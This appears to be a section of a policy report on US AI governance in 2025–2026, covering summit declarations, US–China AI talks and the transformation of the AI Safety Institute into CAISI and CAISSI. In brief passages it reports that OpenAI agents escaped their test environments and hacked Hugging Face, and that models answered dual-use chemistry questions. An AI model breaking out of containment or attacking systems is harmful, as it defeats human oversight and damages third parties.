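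Neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi declaration is legally binding, so legal force cannot explain why the administration signed only the second. The administration also did not object to every idea behind the Paris statement. In his speech, Kratsios called climate and equity "ideological, risk-focused obsessions", yet his government endorsed a declaration about energy efficiency and affordable access for poorer countries. This strengthens the suspicion that the administration objected partly to the vocabulary of the Paris statement. The texts also differ in substance, because the New Delhi declaration omits the UN projects included in the Paris statement.

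Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft labelled "revised" that circulated among EU governments on 10 February, is almost identical to the final text. It already has all the "voluntary" phrases, so they were not a last-minute concession. The draft does not show which government wanted which changes, but American officials could have known what they were being asked to sign well before Kratsios spoke. The speech and the signature therefore probably reflect a single position.

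Kratsios had explained that position more fully at the UN Security Council in September 2025. There he rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. If "global governance" means control by international bodies, signing a declaration that sets up no such body and makes no rules does not contradict that position.

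A smaller inconsistency is that Kratsios also told governments in New Delhi that putting their people first did not mean joining "purely symbolic" international efforts. The declaration the United States signed fits that description well, since its signatories take note of voluntary initiatives. The most likely reason for signing is that it required nothing of the United States and pleased a host to whom it hoped to sell AI, although the administration may have had other reasons.

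### Does the United States accept voluntary cooperation?

Brookings read the signature as a sign that Washington might be open to voluntary, non-binding cooperation while rejecting binding international rules and new governing bodies. Kratsios's remarks on the need for regulatory frameworks, which Brookings cited, are weak evidence for this because he was talking about American law, and a government can want domestic rules without wanting international ones. The US refusal to sign the Paris statement is a bigger problem for this reading, because that statement was also voluntary and evidently that was not enough to get Washington to sign.

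The administration's actions over the rest of 2026 are better evidence. It was willing to cooperate in groups that it led. Pax Silica, a State Department initiative to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths, began in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration. At its second summit, on 25 and 26 June 2026, the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

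Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic growth, again rejected a global framework at that meeting. *US rejects global AI governance* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency IANS, quoted him as urging countries to seek "innovation sovereignty", the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs, instead of trying to control every layer of the stack. In February Kratsios had defined sovereignty as owning and using the best technology. Helberg's version does not require a country to own anything, and he proposed it while the ban on foreign access to Anthropic's models was still in force. Many of the countries that joined Pax Silica wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to American models, according to participants in a July Brookings discussion.

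The administration also attended the UN dialogue that Kratsios had criticised, which met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Katy Strickland spoke for the United States. According to an attendee's notes, *The First UN Global AI Dialogue* (Richardson, 2026), she said that AI would bring large benefits if people adopted it widely and responsibly, and that governments should treat industry as a full partner because companies often understand AI's development better than governments do. Her statement repeated the New Delhi message in a milder tone. It may have found a fair amount of sympathy, because governments had ranked building countries' AI capacity first in the UN's consultations before the meeting, whereas nearly every other group had put safety first.

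Kratsios was blunter at the Security Council on 23 September, where he said that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". France had called the meeting to discuss the risks of the most advanced models, including loss of human control. Those risks had become harder to dismiss as speculative since July, when a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) recounted. The United States still attended such talks, but Kratsios objected to where they might lead.

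Two days later, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. In the White House's version of the announcement, the dialogue and the channel both concern "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quoted that version beside the Chinese one. Economic officials had earlier discussed sharing information about risks and warning each other early of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. The Associated Press report *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) noted that the visit produced no major breakthroughs, but that some experts still thought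 such steps important for keeping problems from escalating.

This agreement is evidence against the idea that the administration cooperates only on trade and adoption, because a channel for AI incidents is a safety measure by almost anyone's definition, including Harris's. The agreement is bilateral, and the two governments announced no common rules or new organisation alongside it. China is willing to go further and does not oppose oversight of AI within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026).

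Trump and Xi disagreed publicly about AI on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

The Brookings reading therefore holds up with two changes. First, the administration will cooperate voluntarily if the text leaves out the UN's projects and language about climate and equity, or if the administration can choose its partners. Second, that cooperation can include the dangers of AI, at least with China, the only country whose models compete with America's.

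### Geneva, 2027

Switzerland will have to decide how much to ask for when it hosts the next summit in June 2027. At the UN dialogue, the Swiss official Jorge Cancio called for realistic expectations, concrete results and "small, steady steps". The Trump administration would probably sign a declaration in that spirit if it were another list of voluntary projects. It would probably refuse, as it did in Paris, to sign a text that endorsed the UN's scientific panel or proposed a permanent body to oversee AI. But the Swiss may find it hard to leave out the UN, since Geneva will have hosted the first UN dialogue on AI less than a year before.

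## The government institute: from the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

Summit declarations commit governments to little, so the record of the small US government body that tests AI models is a better guide to what the government does about AI. Vice President Harris announced the body in London in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI). The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by late October 2026 it had a third name. It has always been part of NIST, the standards agency inside the Commerce Department.

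### The 2023 mandate

In its fact sheet on Harris's trip, the White House said US AISI would write guidelines for evaluating AI and reducing its risks, test models for dangerous capabilities, and work with similar institutes abroad. It would also give regulators technical guidance on topics such as watermarking AI-generated content and preventing discrimination by algorithms.

The guidance for regulators reflected Harris's broad definition of AI safety. An agency that wants to act against biased hiring software, for example, needs a way to measure the bias, and measurement is NIST's specialty. But US AISI could not make rules. Its guidelines were advisory, and companies chose whether to let it test their models.

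### Seoul and San Francisco

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, governments announced a network of these institutes. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (the Network) first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, two weeks after Trump's election. Its ten initial members, which did not include China, were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. US AISI chaired the Network.

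In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) planned to share research, develop common testing practices, agree on how to interpret the results, and help countries at all levels of development take part. It qualified all four plans with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", and much of what countries agreed at Bletchley had been qualified in the same way.

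The U.S. Department of Commerce said in a fact sheet on the meeting that it hoped to avoid "a patchwork of global governance that could hamper innovation". So the Biden administration also worried that foreign rules could hold companies back. It tried to prevent this by agreeing on the science with other governments before their rules diverged.

The members had already tried testing a model together. Experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a trial on Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. They tested its general academic knowledge, its abilities in several languages, and its tendency to invent facts when it should rely on a supplied text. The aim was to learn about testing methods, so they did not test dangerous capabilities. They found that small differences in how testers work can change the results, as can techniques for optimising a model. Two governments could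 therefore test the same model and reach different conclusions, which would make any shared safety threshold hard to apply.

The Network also agreed that risk assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder (involving people outside government), iterative and reproducible. These criteria describe how to assess risk well but don't set a limit on acceptable risk, which governments are likely to disagree about.

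Governments and foundations promised "more than $11 million" for research on synthetic content, such as AI-generated sexual images and material used for fraud. The department listed $3.8 million from the United States, $3 million from the Knight Foundation, $1.42 million a year from Australia, $1 million from the AI Safety Fund, $250,000 from the Omidyar Network, and $1.8 million a year for four years from South Korea. These add up to about $11.3 million with one year of the South Korean money and about $16.7 million with all four, so the published total must include only one year.

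The American share was also less than it looked. It came from USAID, the foreign aid agency, for a wider programme on safe AI in partner countries that included research on synthetic content as only one part. The Trump administration dismantled USAID the following year.

At the same meeting the Biden administration announced the TRAINS task force (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). US AISI led it, working with experts from the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health to test models for risks in areas such as nuclear, chemical and biological security, cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and conventional weapons. One stated purpose was to keep America's lead in AI and stop adversaries from misusing American technology. National security was therefore central to US AISI's work before Trump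 returned to office. The department's account of the San Francisco meeting does not mention discrimination.

### The new name and mandate

After Trump took office, his administration kept US AISI's staff away from the Paris summit but left the institute in place for several months. On 29 May 2025, Axios's *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that the institute would be renamed within days and that an early draft of the press release gave it largely the same responsibilities. Five days later, the official announcement used a different name, without "safety". If Axios's sources were right, officials dropped the word late, after deciding to keep most of the institute's work.

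Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), and said of the change, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." This describes US AISI poorly, because its standards were voluntary. Biden had imposed a compulsory reporting duty, but Trump had already revoked it.

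The mandate in the same statement changed more than Axios's report had suggested.

| | US AISI, 2023 | CAISI, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Home | NIST | NIST |
| Work with developers | Voluntary | Voluntary agreements; CAISI is industry's main contact in government |
| Model tests | Dangerous capabilities | "Demonstrable risks" to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons |
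| Guidance | Guidelines on AI risks; technical guidance for regulators, including on discrimination and watermarking | Guidelines on security; help for industry in developing voluntary standards |
| Adversaries' AI | No separate task | Tests of capabilities, security flaws and hidden malicious behaviour |
| Other governments | Cooperation with foreign institutes | Guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation; ensuring US dominance of international standards |

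The focus on national security explains the omission of discrimination better than the word "demonstrable" does. That word fits the administration's dislike of what Kratsios later called "speculative risks", but researchers can demonstrate that an algorithm treats people unfairly at least as easily as they can show that a chatbot would help someone make a chemical weapon.

Dropping discrimination probably changed the institute's written mandate more than its daily work, since the topic had featured little in San Francisco. The loss of work on synthetic content, which has no equivalent in CAISI's mandate, may matter more. US AISI had helped set an international research agenda on synthetic content and published a guide to reducing its risks. This was the part of its work closest to Harris's deepfake example.

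The intended audience also changed, from regulators who might write or enforce rules under US AISI to companies under CAISI. CAISI represents those companies abroad when foreign governments consider rules that Washington thinks too heavy, which is an unusual job for a testing laboratory. Foreign governments reading its findings have to remember that it is also supposed to promote American technology.

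Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, saw the core mission continuing under a new name, while Paulo Carvao of Harvard saw a change of priorities. The mandate supports both readings because it includes most of the old testing work as well as new commercial and diplomatic tasks, so CAISI's later actions are better evidence.

### Tests and agreements since 2025

Much of CAISI's work would have suited the old AI Safety Institute. CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. The agreements let CAISI test models before and after release, CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reported. The government had also kept its earlier agreements with developers,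 though it had renegotiated them to match Lutnick's instructions.

The clearest case of continuity is DualChem, a chemistry test published in October 2026. The company Scale AI built it with the institute under an agreement announced in February 2025, before the institute was first renamed. The test has 600 questions on "dual-use" chemistry, knowledge that can be used for good or harm, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale tested about 30 leading models, which typically got about half the answers right. The best got about two-thirds.

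Scale's researchers were more surprised by how the models handled risk. They expected models to refuse high-risk questions with little benefit, but found no such pattern. Even when a model identified a question as possibly dual-use, it usually answered. The government chose chemistry as the subject. Harris, Sunak and Lutnick all wanted testers to find this sort of weakness.

CAISI also took on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Its AI Agent Standards Initiative, which the White House promoted in New Delhi, is meant to make agents secure, able to work with one another and trustworthy enough for wide adoption. Making agents safer also helps companies sell them, since few businesses will want to give an agent their passwords if an attacker can easily take control of it.

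Other evidence supports Carvao. In a presentation on 27 March 2026, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for CAISI:

- spreading AI through the American economy
- shaping the international environment so that other countries adopt American AI
- tracking competition with China
- supporting the secure deployment of American AI
- protecting American AI from adversaries

Only the fourth is close to what US AISI was set up to do. In May NIST also renamed the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of outside organisations that had worked with the institute, as the NIST AI Consortium. According to ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026), the consortium now focuses on measurement, innovation and adoption, and its work includes promoting American technology.

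The evaluated models that NIST names in its list of CAISI's work are all Chinese: several from DeepSeek, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, and GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 from Z.ai. A practical reason is that both companies release their models for anyone to download, whereas American companies often show the government a model in confidence before its release. But confidentiality does not rule out publication, since US AISI had publicised a joint pre-release test with its British counterpart. The public therefore learns more from CAISI about the weaknesses of Chinese models than about those of the American models that most Americans use.

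### The Network under Trump

The Network also survived with the same ten members, but it dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. The United States still takes part, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). CAISI hosted the members in San Diego in December 2025, alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. In February 2026 the Network published a list of good practices and open questions for automated tests of AI models, and its members planned further talks at the New Delhi summit.

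This work follows directly from the Llama trial. The administration continued it while Kratsios was rejecting global governance, but the Network, like the New Delhi declaration, imposes no binding obligations.

The administration said it was taking part because it wanted technical practices that promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Harris would probably have accepted the first and third aims, though she would have listed safety beside them. NIST also wrote that CAISI had founded the Network in November 2024, seven months before the institute was renamed CAISI. The administration was evidently willing to take credit for one of Biden's projects once the project had a title it preferred. NIST did not say who chairs the Network now.

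### Secrecy and the role of the NSA

In spring 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model showed how unprepared the government was for a sudden advance in AI's hacking ability. The White House hurriedly set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called in bank heads, according to the think tank IFP. Weeks after the release, the agency that defends the country's critical infrastructure still had no access to the model.

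Trump responded on 2 June with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). He told officials to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities, and had the director of the NSA decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Trump stated that nothing in this part of the order authorises compulsory licensing.

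The order partly returns to Biden's policy, because the government again wants to examine the most powerful models early. But Biden had required companies to hand over their test results, while Trump only invites them to share the models. The order also reduces the testing institute's role. In November 2024, US AISI led the TRAINS task force and the NSA was a member. Under the 2026 order, the NSA is one of the agencies in charge, those agencies only consult the director of NIST, and Trump did not mention CAISI. This does not contradict CAISI's 2025 mandate, which put it in charge of unclassified evaluations only, but the government now does some of its most important tests elsewhere and in secret. The order covers only cyber capabilities, so CAISI keeps its work on chemical and biological risks.

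Eight days later, citing unnamed sources, Hsiao (2026) wrote in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November.

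The Associated Press went further and reported that the centre had "stopped publishing its research", which is too strong for the whole period since June. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 after the model's release on 16 June, and by early December NIST's list also included GLM-5.3, released in August, and new draft guidance. Some of this may have appeared after the Associated Press story. The reported order seems to have restricted what the public can learn about leading American models without ending publication altogether.

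Some secrecy is defensible, since a detailed report on how well a model finds software flaws could help attackers choose their tools. But the government could publish a general finding without the details. If it publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether a company's safety claims are true or whether officials ignored a bad result.

### The centre in December 2026

The institute's latest name is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI, as Compton reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). This probably explains the new name, which was in use by late October. The mandate in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is almost word for word the one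 from June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI", so the second renaming, unlike the first, changed almost nothing but the language.

The centre is small and has had trouble keeping a director. The Associated Press reported that the government hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days. *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the administration's first choice had been Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher. Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, took over in late April and resigned in July. Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026) reports that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then became the centre's acting head as well. The centre still had no permanent director in November.

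CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, thinks it probably needs close to $100 million, and even Kratsios told lawmakers that it would benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Because the mandate is broad and the budget small, every evaluation of a Chinese model and every campaign against a foreign rule takes staff away from other work. Doing all the tasks well would require more funding from the administration.

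Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that political appointees will soften findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, but for now the critics have the stronger point, because the centre publishes so little about American models that nobody outside would notice if a finding changed.

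Even so, the centre's newest work would look familiar to the people who set up US AISI. One draft, open for public comment until 22 February 2027, is about measuring "uplift", the extra help an AI system gives someone beyond what they already know. Another document covers how developers should prepare for and respond to incidents during AI training and evaluation. Such incidents have been a practical concern since OpenAI's agents escaped in July, and they are close to the loss of control that Sunak had worried about.

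On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Obernolte that would write the centre into law and authorise funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Without such a law, a future commerce secretary could change the centre's mandate as easily as Lutnick did.
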